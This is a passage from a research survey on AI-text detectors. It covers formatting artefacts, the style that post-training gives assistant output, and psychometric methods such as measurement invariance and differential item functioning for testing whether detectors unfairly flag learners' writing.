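| M4 arXiv abstracts | 0.996 | 0.267 | 0.121 | −0.019 |
| COLING arXiv abstracts | 0.943 | 0.207 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.822 | 0.097 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| IDMGSP introductions | 0.785 | −0.171 | −0.005 | 0.046 |
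| CHEAT abstracts | 0.519 | −0.010 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Rewrapping the lines of the arXiv abstracts lowered the HC3 detector's machine score by 0.20 to 0.27 and reversed about half of its correct flags (an Artifact Reliance Score of 0.42 to 0.58). The paper's abstract gives 20–27% as the share of reversed decisions, but in the results that range is the drop in score. The GPT-2 detector relied on formatting less, and RADAR's score hardly changed.

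RADAR's result on the abstracts is weaker evidence than it looks, because RADAR flagged only 23% to 33% of the machine abstracts, which left few correct flags for the edit to reverse. The M4 peer reviews are a better test because RADAR flagged 98% of the machine-written ones. The edit reversed no more of these flags than the placebo did, while the HC3 detector lost a net 31% of its correct flags.

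The IDMGSP introductions are a useful control because their formatting difference is in the opposite direction, with line breaks in 24% of the machine texts and none of the human texts. If the HC3 detector responds to line breaks, the placebo should reverse more correct flags here than the human-style edit does. The placebo reversed 42% of them, compared with 8% for the human-style edit. On CHEAT, where the two classes have similar formatting, neither edit had much effect.

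Line breaks made machine text harder to detect, but their absence rarely caused the detectors to flag human text. Giving correctly classified human texts the machine formatting changed at most 2% of decisions for any of the three detectors.

### What normalising the format achieves

Some classifiers cannot detect line breaks. A tokenizer splits a text into tokens before a neural network processes it, and the tokenizer for the model DeBERTa discards line breaks and extra spaces. RoBERTa's keeps them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on each arXiv set and tested them on other texts from the same set. RoBERTa scored at least 0.995, while DeBERTa scored between 0.69 and 0.77. A competition using these texts would have ranked RoBERTa far ahead because its tokenizer keeps line breaks and extra spaces, which has nothing to do with recognising machine writing.

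RoBERTa lost its advantage on text from other collections. After training on the raw arXiv abstracts, it scored 0.333 on each of four such sets, which means it gave every text the same label. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the formatting before training, its average score on those four sets rose to 0.652.

Across all ten training sets, the gain was smaller. Normalising raised RoBERTa's average score on other sets from 0.662 to 0.692 and lowered its score on its own set from 0.981 to 0.907. The gap shrank by a third, mostly because the inflated score on its own set fell. Normalising stopped the classifiers from learning the artefact, but they still transferred poorly to other sets.

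In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) found the same with texts they had cleaned from the start. They removed headings, bullet points, stock openings such as "Certainly!" and other traces of the source, and asked for machine texts of the same length as the human ones. Their classifiers were nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but those trained on scientific abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news, compared with 50% for guessing.

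Xia and colleagues tested whether shifts in any of 80 linguistic features could explain these failures. After they corrected for the chance correlations expected with so many features, no single feature explained the failures between types of text. Passive verbs, which are common in abstracts, had seemed a possible explanation before the correction. Accuracy on text from unfamiliar models did correlate with particular features, most strongly the past tense for DeBERTa and the pronoun "it" for RoBERTa.

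### Cues that change with the training data

Two studies from 2026 tried to identify the cues directly with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features by measuring how much the score changes when each one is added. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.5 with no information, 0.7 with feature A, 0.6 with feature B and 0.9 with both. Feature A adds 0.2 on its own and 0.3 when B is already present, so its contribution is the average, 0.25. Feature B's contribution is 0.15, and the two add up to the full rise of 0.4.

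*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* applied SHAP to classifiers trained on two competition datasets. On PAN-CLEF, which contains essays, news and fiction, the most important feature was the diversity of parts of speech. On COLING, the most important features were the number of paragraphs and how well the text compresses. One classifier trained on PAN-CLEF had an F1 of 97 on PAN-CLEF and 67 on COLING.

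The paragraph count is probably the line-break artefact again, since the program counted a new paragraph at every line break. The human texts that the COLING classifier got right had a median of 17 "paragraphs" and 212 words, or roughly 12 words per paragraph, which is about the length of a wrapped line. The human texts it wrongly flagged had a median of one paragraph. In a sample of 10,000 texts, it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 written by people. Unlike the three detectors above, this classifier apparently was more likely to flag human texts that lacked line breaks.

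The drop from 97 to 67 may partly have a technical cause. The study defines part-of-speech diversity as entropy and reports averages for human texts of about 2.3 in PAN-CLEF and 12.0 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require about 4,000 tags, and English taggers use a few dozen, so the two averages can't come from the same calculation. A classifier that depended on this feature would have failed on COLING regardless of how the texts were written.

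The same study contains evidence that some cues carry over. On a third collection, the best single classifier trained on PAN-CLEF had an average F1 of 64, but combining four such classifiers raised it to 95. Among newer models, the best PAN-CLEF classifier missed 23% of texts from GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of those from Gemini 3 Pro, while the best COLING classifier missed 3% and 18%, respectively.

Morloher and colleagues show that training data can greatly change how often the same network mistakes human writing for machine text. They tested RoBERTa on 1,199 human news articles, shortened to about 150 words. It flagged 43% of them after training on a version of HC3, but only one article after training on a more varied collection. The model trained on the more varied collection still flagged 17% of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions.

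In the news test, the words "If", "interested" and "questions" made some of the largest contributions to a machine verdict, as measured by SHAP. They come from closing lines that invite readers to get in touch. Morloher and colleagues attribute these lines to the helpful manner of AI assistants, but their prompt asked the models to write as a reporter for a neighbourhood app, while the human articles were national news from HuffPost. Friendly invitations would also suit a human reporter writing for that app.

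The paper attributes the flagging of human-written Wikipedia introductions to the formal, factual style of encyclopedias. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin: a few individual texts, in one of which the words that contributed most to the classification were "John", "original" and "an". The paper also suggests that the human-written introductions were unusually even in their predictability, but it does not measure this.

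### Features that stay stable and features that reverse

A classifier could use just a few features if they separated human from machine text everywhere. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) tested 284 features across ten types of text and 30 models to look for such a set. Only lexical richness, the variety of a text's vocabulary, stayed useful across nearly all of them. One measure of it is the number of distinct words divided by the total, so "The cat saw the dog", with four distinct words out of five, scores 0.8.

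A classifier with all 284 features had a macro-F1 of 0.811 on new types of text from models absent from the training data. The score dropped to 0.575 without the three measures of lexical richness and rose to 0.894 with only those three. The other 281 features had made the classifier worse, presumably because their relation to origin in the training data did not hold in the new texts.

Lexical richness may still be less dependable than this suggests. It made almost no difference on passages from SQuAD, a set of encyclopedia-style texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, the average share of distinct words is higher for machine texts than for human texts in PAN-CLEF (0.59 against 0.56), lower in COLING (0.61 against 0.63) and equal in the third collection. Differences in text length may explain some of this variation, because the share falls as a text gets longer. People also differ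 in the range of their vocabulary, so even a stable sign of machine text can put some human writers at a disadvantage.

A feature that suggests machine origin in one kind of text can also suggest human origin in another. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained three models on books by seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and had them continue passages in each author's style. Most of their tests used predictability scores. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT text to 0.09 on one model's imitations, which means it nearly always rated the real authors' writing as more machine-like than the imitations.

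To find what had reversed, Gao and colleagues represented each text as a list of numbers taken from inside GPT-2. They subtracted the human list from the machine list, once for ordinary texts (v) and once for imitations (u), and looked for the direction w that makes the sum of (w·v)(w·u) over many pairs as negative as possible. If machine texts lie 2 units above human texts along w among ordinary texts and 3 units below them among the imitations, the product is −6. They relate this direction to how varied the text is. Ordinary machine text is less varied than human text, but the imitations could be more varied, and less coherent, than the originals.

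Memorisation might also contribute, since these are famous books. On imitations of ordinary bloggers, whose writing the models are less likely to have memorised, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.99 for one model to 0.58 for GPT-4o, which is only slightly better than chance. Trained classifiers can learn from examples of the imitations. In tests by Gao and colleagues, classifiers trained this way did well on that kind of text, but the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds.

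## The style that post-training gives machine text

Most machine texts in detection research come from assistants such as ChatGPT, which are language models with extra training in how to respond to people. This training changes how they write, so a classifier that separates their texts from human writing may have learned to recognise machine text in general, or only the way assistants write. Researchers can test which by running detectors on text from models that have not had the extra training.

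### From base model to assistant

Developers begin with a base model, which learns only to continue text. Given "Write a letter to my landlord", it may add another exercise, such as "Write a letter to your bank", instead of writing the letter. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) describes the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) outlines an influential view that a model gets its knowledge before post-training, which mainly teaches it a format and style for its responses.

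The rankings often come from people, who tend to favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and consider it a basic cause of the narrow range of assistants' answers. In the standard theory of preference training, even a slight bias can have a large effect:

trained odds = base odds × (rater odds)^(1/β)

The odds compare two possible answers, and β controls how closely the trained model must stick to the base model. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either of two equally good sentences, and raters choose the more familiar one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 0.1, the trained odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, and the less familiar sentence almost disappears. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but better training would only bring it closer. Zhang and colleagues likewise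 say that biased preference data would narrow a model's output even if the rest of the process were perfect.

The example answers used in fine-tuning can also narrow a model's output, before raters' rankings are used. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through post-training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. One version, fine-tuned on the worked reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. A second version started from the first one's fine-tuned weights and was fine-tuned further on example answers from more sources. It stood 38% below the base model after fine-tuning and lost another 23% in preference training. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning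 kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. The variety of wording held steady or increased, however, so these figures for meaning don't show that style narrowed to the same degree.

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured something closer to what detectors use. They generated 200 very short stories with the model from each training stage of two open families, then measured the stories' average surprisal with the other family's base model. For the Zephyr family, supervised fine-tuning lowered average surprisal from 2.11 to 1.58, a fall in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9. For OLMo-2, average surprisal fell by 9%. Preference training did not lower it further in either family. Post-training therefore produced some of the predictability that detectors such as Binoculars test for, but the amount differed greatly between the two families, which may be one reason those detectors catch some models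 and miss others.

### The assistant register

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed description of the resulting style. The researchers collected 12,000 human texts of six kinds, from academic articles to film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models, had each write the next 500 words, and compared the results with the second human passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions of two sizes of Llama 3. All six models gave a usable continuation for 8,290 of the texts.

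The researchers counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to describe registers. The table lists some of the largest differences in grammar and vocabulary, with invented examples for the grammar.

| Feature | Example | Rate compared with human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present participial clauses | "The firm cut costs, closing two plants" | 2 to 5 times, instruction-tuned models |
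| Nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) | "the reduction of costs" | 1.5 to 2 times, instruction-tuned models |
| Passives that name no agent | "Two plants were closed" | About half, GPT-4o |
| "Camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry", "intricate" | | Over 100 times, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |

The base versions of Llama 3 used the grammatical features at rates much closer to human rates. The larger models wrote in largely the same style as the smaller ones. Reinhart and colleagues therefore attribute the style mainly to instruction tuning rather than to the texts used to train the base models. They could compare base and instruction-tuned versions only for Llama, because OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o.

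Participial clauses and nominalisations pack a lot of information into a sentence, as academic prose does. According to Reinhart's summary in *LLM style*, the models wrote this way even when they were continuing fiction or a television script and the prompt asked for the same style, tone and diction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly found that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when models made only minimal edits to existing essays, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%, while people's own revisions typically changed each word class by less than 5%.

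Reinhart says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI* that models "write a certain way" and, unlike people, don't necessarily adapt to the situation. We call this default the assistant register. It is the dense, polished and impersonal prose that post-trained models tend to use whether or not it suits the occasion. It overlaps with formal human writing, but GPT-4o uses fewer passives than scientists do, and models use words such as "tapestry" that scientists rarely use to describe results. A detector could in principle recognise the assistant register without flagging formal prose in general.

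The register also varies between models. GPT-4o joins clauses with words such as "and" less often than people do, while Llama 3 does so more often. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more familiar each story became to a model through post-training. The stories that became more familiar were largely the same for the trained models of both families (correlations of 0.68 and 0.80), which suggests a shared chatbot style. But much of the change between post-training stages was specific to one family. A detector trained on text from one company's assistant may therefore partly learn that company's style.

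How consistently models write in this register depends on the task. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that prompting reduced some of ChatGPT's differences from human writers only slightly. A more specific prompt may reduce them further. When Laubrock had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write messages for a German group chat, neither model later labelled more than 14% of its own messages as AI.

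### Detectors on base-model text

If detectors respond to machine origin, they should flag a base model's text about as often as an assistant's. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, by Anand, Singh and colleagues, tested this by comparing three continuations of each opening: the human author's own, one from a base model, and one from the post-trained version of the same model.

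The openings came from 100 each of scientific abstracts, short stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. Nearly all of the human texts predate ChatGPT. The models were open ones such as Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and both versions of each used the same sampling settings. The researchers kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human continuation's, and they removed the opening before running the detectors.

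At their usual thresholds, Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of the base models' as machine-written, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. A machine wrote all of these texts, so machine origin alone cannot explain the difference.

Nearly all the other detectors also flagged assistant text more often than base-model text, though by smaller margins. The exception was Fast-DetectGPT, which Anand and colleagues consider unreliable because it flagged more human texts. That explanation is incomplete, since Fast-DetectGPT was more accurate overall (88%) than Binoculars (82%), which did show the difference. A detector that flags a lot of text of every kind may already flag so much base-model text that its rate for assistant text can't be much higher.

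The gap was largest for the two most accurate detectors, Pangram (98%) and GPTZero (91%), and Anand and colleagues take this as support for their conclusion. But they measured accuracy by how well a detector separates human text from assistant text. A detector that recognised only the assistant register would score very well on that test and still miss base-model text. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether the best detectors are good at recognising machine origin.

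### Overlap with existing human text

Anand and colleagues also compared the continuations without using a detector. They built a searchable collection of about 3.5 terabytes of public text, almost all from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that appears verbatim in the collection. The average length of these runs is the overlap density:

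overlap density = (1/N) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N)

N is the number of words, and ℓᵢ is the length of the run that starts at word i. Suppose the first three words of a five-word text appear together in the collection, as do the last two, but no run spanning both groups does. The lengths are 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the density is 1.8.

A second measure, coverage, is the share of words that lie in matching runs of at least ten words.

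| Genre | Density: human | Density: base | Density: assistant | Coverage: human | Coverage: base | Coverage: assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 65% | 38% | 24% |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 68% | 26% | 12% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 52% | 13% | 8% |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 55% | 25% | 12% |

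In every genre, human text overlaps most with the collection, base-model text less and assistant text least. The high human figures are weak evidence about style because the collection includes sources of the human texts, such as Reddit stories and the essay website, so some human continuations probably match copies of themselves. The differences are smallest for opinion pieces, whose source the collection covers less well.

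The gap between base models and assistants is more informative, since neither wrote the texts in the collection. It fits the idea that post-training moves a model away from the wording of ordinary human text. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training makes stories more predictable. Lower overlap and lower surprisal are compatible, because a sentence can consist of expected words and still be new.

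### Other explanations for the gap

The two versions of each model received different prompts. For a short story, the base model was given a line announcing a story, followed by about 100 tokens of its opening. The assistant was told to write a story on a given theme, beginning with the first 50 tokens of that opening. Anand and colleagues repeated the test on three model pairs, using the base model's prompt for both versions. The detection rate was still higher for the assistant, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 31 for Qwen 2.5 and 90 for Gemma 2. The prompt's format therefore explains part of the gap, perhaps a large part for Qwen, but not all of it. However, the assistants wrote noticeably worse text when forced to continue a raw passage, which weakens this control.

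A base model's text may also look human partly because it stays close to a human opening, which gives the model more human prose to imitate than the assistant has. If this were the whole explanation, base-model text should lose its advantage after a machine-written opening, but *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen3 after both human and machine-written openings.

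A base model given the start of a text from its training data might also recite the rest, and a detector would then be partly right to call the result human. The coverage figures make this plausible for scientific abstracts, where 38% of the base models' words lie in long matching runs, although some of these runs will be stock phrases. Recitation is much less plausible for opinion pieces and college essays, where coverage is 8% and 13%. Pangram and GPTZero generally flagged far more assistant text than base-model text in those genres too.

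Base models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves or produce nonsense, so Anand and colleagues also used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to help select continuations without these faults. This makes the comparison fairer, because detectors could otherwise be reacting to the faults. But the 9.2% and 2.9% figures apply only to the selected output. Detectors might flag unselected base-model text more often, for instance because of its repetition.

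Even the selected texts differed in fluency. In a comparison using 50 of the openings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the assistant's continuation more fluent 94% of the time and rated it 1.7 points higher on a five-point scale. Post-training changed both fluency and register, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Fluency alone is unlikely to explain the flags, because Pangram passes a lot of fluent human prose, but it could contribute in combination with features of the assistant register.

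### Is there anything else to detect?

Base-model text also differs from human text. For each model, Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish its passages from human ones, using only the 66 features. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can use interactions between features, were typically 93% to 98% accurate. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, did about as well on the instruction-tuned models but was only about 75% accurate on the Llama base models. The base models' text therefore differed from human text mostly in how features combine, and less in how often each one occurs. Some of the difference may come from these base models' tendency to repeat text.

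These classifiers did not learn a general sign of machine origin, though. Reinhart and colleagues tested them on abstracts written by humans and by GPT-3.5, another post-trained model. The change of genre made the test hard for all of them. The classifiers trained on instruction-tuned models still did better than chance, while those trained on base models were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

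In most of the models they tested, Anand and colleagues also found an activation direction linked to the style that detectors pick up. They could not determine which part of post-training produces the style, because example answers, preference rankings, safety rules and formatting conventions all differ between a base model and the assistant built from it.

Few people use base models to write essays or reports, because these models don't reliably follow instructions. A detector that misses base-model text can still have low error rates on the writing that schools and publishers usually receive, and its developers have little reason to train it on anything else. For such writing, the assistant register is a good proxy for machine origin as long as people rarely use it and assistants rarely use any other. Either condition can stop holding while the detector stays the same, for example if people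 pick up phrases from chatbots or ask chatbots for a different style.

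## How to test a detector for measurement invariance

If a detector measures only origin, its scores for human-written texts should not depend on who wrote them or in what style. Psychometricians, who study how well tests measure what they are supposed to measure, call this property measurement invariance. They developed ways to check it in exams, where people of equal ability might get different results because of their background. The same methods work for detectors, and in one respect the task is easier, because researchers can collect texts whose origin they know but can't observe a person's ability directly.

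### The definition

The psychometricians William Meredith and Roger Millsap call a test invariant if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. With origin in place of ability, the condition for a detector is:

P(score | origin, group) = P(score | origin)

The bar means "given". Suppose 3% of all human texts score above 0.8. An invariant detector then scores 3% of native speakers' texts and 3% of learners' texts above 0.8, and the two groups' shares also match at every other cut-off.

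The groups can be kinds of text instead of groups of people. A researcher could compare human-written leases with human-written chat messages to check whether a detector responds to register. Binoculars fails a test of this kind because its false positive rate varied widely between three collections of text.

Invariance alone doesn't make a detector useful. A program that gave every text a random score would be invariant but couldn't tell human from machine writing.

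### Equalised odds

Machine-learning researchers use almost the same condition under the name equalised odds. *Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory* (2024) writes it as:

P(Ŷ | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For a detector, Ŷ is the verdict, A is the writer's group and Y is the true origin. The equation holds for human texts (y = 0) if the false positive rate is the same in both groups, and for machine texts (y = 1) if the detector catches the same share of them in both groups.

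Equalised odds differs from invariance only in using verdicts instead of scores. A detector is invariant if and only if it satisfies equalised odds at every threshold, so checking one threshold is not enough. If every native speaker's text scores 0.1 and every learner's text scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 gives both groups a false positive rate of zero, but a threshold of 0.3 flags all the learners.

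The criterion is older than machine-learning research on fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to a 1976 article on educational testing, published four decades before the name "equalised odds" appeared. The 1976 article did not recommend the criterion, partly because its authors believed, mistakenly according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, that it could hold only if both groups contained the same share of qualified people. A detector can have equal error rates for two groups of students even if one group uses chatbots far more, although flagged text from that group would then be more likely to be machine-written.

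Researchers can usually test only the half of the criterion that concerns human texts. In the 2023 data that tidymodels analyses, the variable for native speakers is blank for every AI-written essay, because a language model has no first language. Researchers could test the other half by asking learners and native speakers to generate essays with their own chatbot prompts, then comparing how often a detector fails to flag each group's essays.

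For human texts, the comparison needs no special statistics. The detectors in those data flagged 390 of 637 texts by non-native writers (61%) and 59 of 1,831 by native writers (3%). Crossplag had the smallest difference in false positive rates, at 46 percentage points. The scores were therefore not invariant between the two sets of essays, but these figures don't show which difference between the sets was responsible.

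### Differential item functioning

Exam designers face a similar problem when one group does worse than another on a question. The group may know less of the subject, or the question may be harder for them for some other reason. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, give the example of a mathematics question that demands advanced reading. Pupils with weaker language skills may get it wrong even when they know the mathematics as well as other pupils.

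A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people matched on ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, the difference between groups before matching. The measure used to match people is called the matching variable. In an exam, it is usually the total score, which stands in for ability.

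To apply this to a detector, researchers can treat each text as a test-taker and the verdict, flagged or not, as its answer to a question. The natural matching variable is origin. All human texts match on origin, so for them the test is a comparison of false positive rates. Researchers can also match the human texts on another variable, such as predictability, to learn more about where a difference in those rates comes from.

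### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher has 2,000 human-written texts, 1,000 by native speakers and 1,000 by learners. A fixed measure classes 200 of the native speakers' texts and 700 of the learners' texts as predictable, and the rest as not predictable. Detectors A and B give identical results on the native speakers' texts. Within each level of predictability, Detector A wrongly flags learners' texts as machine-written at the same rate as native speakers' texts, while Detector B flags them at a higher rate.

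| Texts | Native speakers, flagged by A or B | Learners, flagged by A | Learners, flagged by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable | 40 of 200 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |
| Other | 16 of 800 (2%) | 6 of 300 (2%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| All | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) | 146 of 1,000 (14.6%) | 222 of 1,000 (22.2%) |

Detector A flags learners' texts 2.6 times as often as native speakers' texts overall, but it flags both groups at the same rate when the texts are equally predictable. The whole gap arises because learners wrote more of the predictable texts.

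The standard way to summarise the matched comparison is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to exam questions. It combines the tables for all levels of the matching variable:

α = Σₖ (aₖ × dₖ / nₖ) ÷ Σₖ (bₖ × cₖ / nₖ)

At each level k, the detector flags a of the learners' texts and passes b, and it flags c of the native speakers' texts and passes d. The total number of texts is n. A value of 1 means that matched texts from the two groups have the same odds of being flagged.

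For Detector B, the predictable texts contribute 210 × 160 / 900 = 37.3 to the upper sum and 490 × 40 / 900 = 21.8 to the lower sum. The other texts contribute 12 × 784 / 1,100 = 8.6 and 288 × 16 / 1,100 = 4.2. The sums are 45.9 and 26.0, so α is 1.77. For Detector A, the two sums are equal, so α is 1, although its odds ratio without matching is 2.88.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that produces the TOEFL and GRE exams, converts α to its own scale by multiplying the natural logarithm of α by −2.35. The sign depends only on which group comes first in the formula. An absolute value below 1 is classed as negligible, 1 to 1.5 as moderate and above 1.5 as large, with further conditions on statistical significance. Detector B's absolute value is 1.34, a moderate effect. In *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, Zwick (2012) examines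 how strict these rules are and how many test-takers they require.

The effect is also statistically significant, with a Mantel-Haenszel chi-squared of 10.3 (p ≈ 0.001). With a tenth as many texts and the same rates, chi-squared would be about 0.6, and a researcher could easily conclude that Detector B had no matched difference.

An odds ratio is hard to translate into numbers of accused students. According to Dorans and Holland, ETS uses Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and standardisation to describe it. Standardisation averages the difference in rates across levels, usually weighted by how many members of the group of interest are at each level. For Detector B, this average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 percentage points. The total gap between learners and native speakers is 16.6 points, so the other 9 points are associated with the difference in predictability. Detector A's total gap is 9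 points, all associated with that difference.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The Mantel-Haenszel ratio averages over levels, so opposite differences can cancel out. Suppose a detector flags 30% of learners' formal essays and 20% of native speakers', and these rates are reversed for informal essays. With 500 essays in each of the four sets, α is exactly 1, even though the detector flags the two groups at different rates in both registers.

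A difference that is the same at every level of the matching variable is called uniform DIF. If it changes size or direction between levels, it is non-uniform. Swaminathan and Rogers introduced a test for both in 1990, based on logistic regression:

log odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃(M × G)

M is the matching variable, and G is 1 for learners and 0 for native speakers. The researcher fits a model with M alone, then adds G, then adds the product of M and G. If adding G improves the fit, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

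For Detector B, let M be 1 for predictable texts and 0 for the others. β₂ is then 0.71, so among the other texts learners have e^0.71, or about 2.04, times the odds of a flag. β₃ is −0.17, which reduces the ratio to 1.71 among predictable texts. The standard error of β₃ is about 0.43, so this difference is well within sampling error and the data are consistent with uniform DIF. In the example with formal and informal essays, β₂ is −0.54 and β₃ is 1.08, so the model detects a reversal between the two kinds of essay that the Mantel-Haenszel ratio misses.

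The two methods can disagree even when nothing cancels out, because researchers use different rules for what counts as a meaningful effect. Zeinfeld and colleagues used both to compare students and chatbots on 40 questions from a university entrance exam. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 29 questions, whereas logistic regression flagged only 10. For logistic regression, they counted an effect as meaningful only if it raised McFadden's R², a measure of how much the predictors improve a model's fit, by at least 0.035. Adding the writer's group raises Detector B's R² by only about 0.007, so the detector shows no meaningful effect by this rule, although it shows a moderate one by the ETS rule. A researcher therefore needs to choose the rule before seeing the results.

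As a placebo check, Zeinfeld and colleagues also replaced the chatbots with random samples of students, repeated the whole analysis on 50 such datasets and counted how often it still found DIF. A researcher studying a detector could similarly split native speakers at random into two groups, repeatedly. If the method often finds a difference between the groups, there is little reason to trust its findings about learners.

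### Predictability is not origin

Detector A isn't invariant, even though its odds ratio is 1. The definition of invariance conditions on origin, and every text in the example is human-written, yet Detector A flags 14.6% of one group's texts and 5.6% of the other's. The odds ratio shows only that it flags equally predictable texts from the two groups at the same rate. That doesn't help a learner who is wrongly flagged, even if a native speaker with equally predictable prose would have faced the same risk.

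Whether matching on a variable justifies a gap between groups depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, explains this with causal diagrams. If a person's background affects their ability, and their ability affects their answer, then ability is a "resolving mediator". It justifies a difference between groups because it is what the test measures. A path from background to the answer that bypasses ability is unfair. On this view, predictable wording would justify a difference only in a test of predictability. A detector is supposed to measure origin, so a path from first language through predictable wording to a flag is a measurement fault.

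Predictable wording may be real evidence of machine origin, at least for some generators, and a detector has only wording and formatting to go on. If learners' prose resembles machine prose in every respect that a detector can use, no threshold will separate the two, and some gap may be unavoidable. Even then, the gap would still exist, and predictability would still not be the same thing as machine origin. It is also unclear whether the resemblance is that complete, because a detector that combines many cues may be able to separate predictable human prose from machine prose.

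Matching on predictability gives evidence about how a gap arises. If the gap disappears after matching, as with Detector A, a developer would look for ways to make the score depend less on predictable wording. If much of it remains, as with Detector B, something else about the learners' texts probably contributes, such as particular errors, a narrower vocabulary or shorter sentences.

Suk stresses that DIF and equalised odds can establish that a disparity exists but not what causes it, even with unlimited data. A detector that seems to respond to predictability might really respond to another trait that varies with it. To separate the two, a researcher would have to change a text's wording while keeping its author the same, and see whether the score changes.

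### Choosing a matching variable

Some differences between groups of texts come from the way researchers collected them. In the data from 2023, the learners' essays include answers to the TOEFL exam, and the native speakers' texts include college essays. A timed exam answer might be more predictable whoever writes it, so a researcher may mistake an effect of the task for an effect of the writer's first language. To avoid this, researchers can match the texts on topic, length, time limit and year, or better, keep these the same by giving both groups one task.

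Writing in a second language can make text more predictable, so matching texts on predictability can remove part of the difference the researcher set out to measure. A sensible order is to make the tasks comparable, compare false positive rates between first- and second-language writers to see whether the detector is invariant, and only then match on predictability to see whether it explains any difference.

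The matching variable must also differ from the detector's own score. Suppose a detector flags every text with a perplexity below 5, and a researcher matches texts on that same perplexity. All texts at a given level get the same verdict, so the matched groups will show no difference even if the detector flags many more learners overall. Measuring predictability with another language model helps only partly if the two models rate most texts alike.

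Coarse matching causes the opposite error, making DIF appear where there is none. Allen and Donoghue (1992), in *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF*, used simulations to compare matching on each separate test score ("thin") with matching on pooled ranges of scores ("thick"). The worked example above uses only two levels, the thickest matching possible, and this could account for Detector B's entire matched difference.

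Suppose some of the predictable texts are very predictable and the rest are fairly predictable, and Detector B flags 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second in both groups. If two thirds of the learners' predictable texts are very predictable, but only one third of the native speakers' are, Detector B will flag 30% of the learners' predictable texts and 20% of the native speakers', as in the table. A similar split of the other texts, with rates of 5% and 1%, produces the 4% and 2%. Matching the texts more finely on predictability would then give an odds ratio of 1 for Detector B too.

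### Several detectors as one test

Exam designers usually judge each question against the total score. One could test detectors the same way, treating each detector as a question and the number of detectors that flag a text as that text's total score. A detector would stand out as biased if it flagged learners' texts more often than native speakers' texts with the same total.

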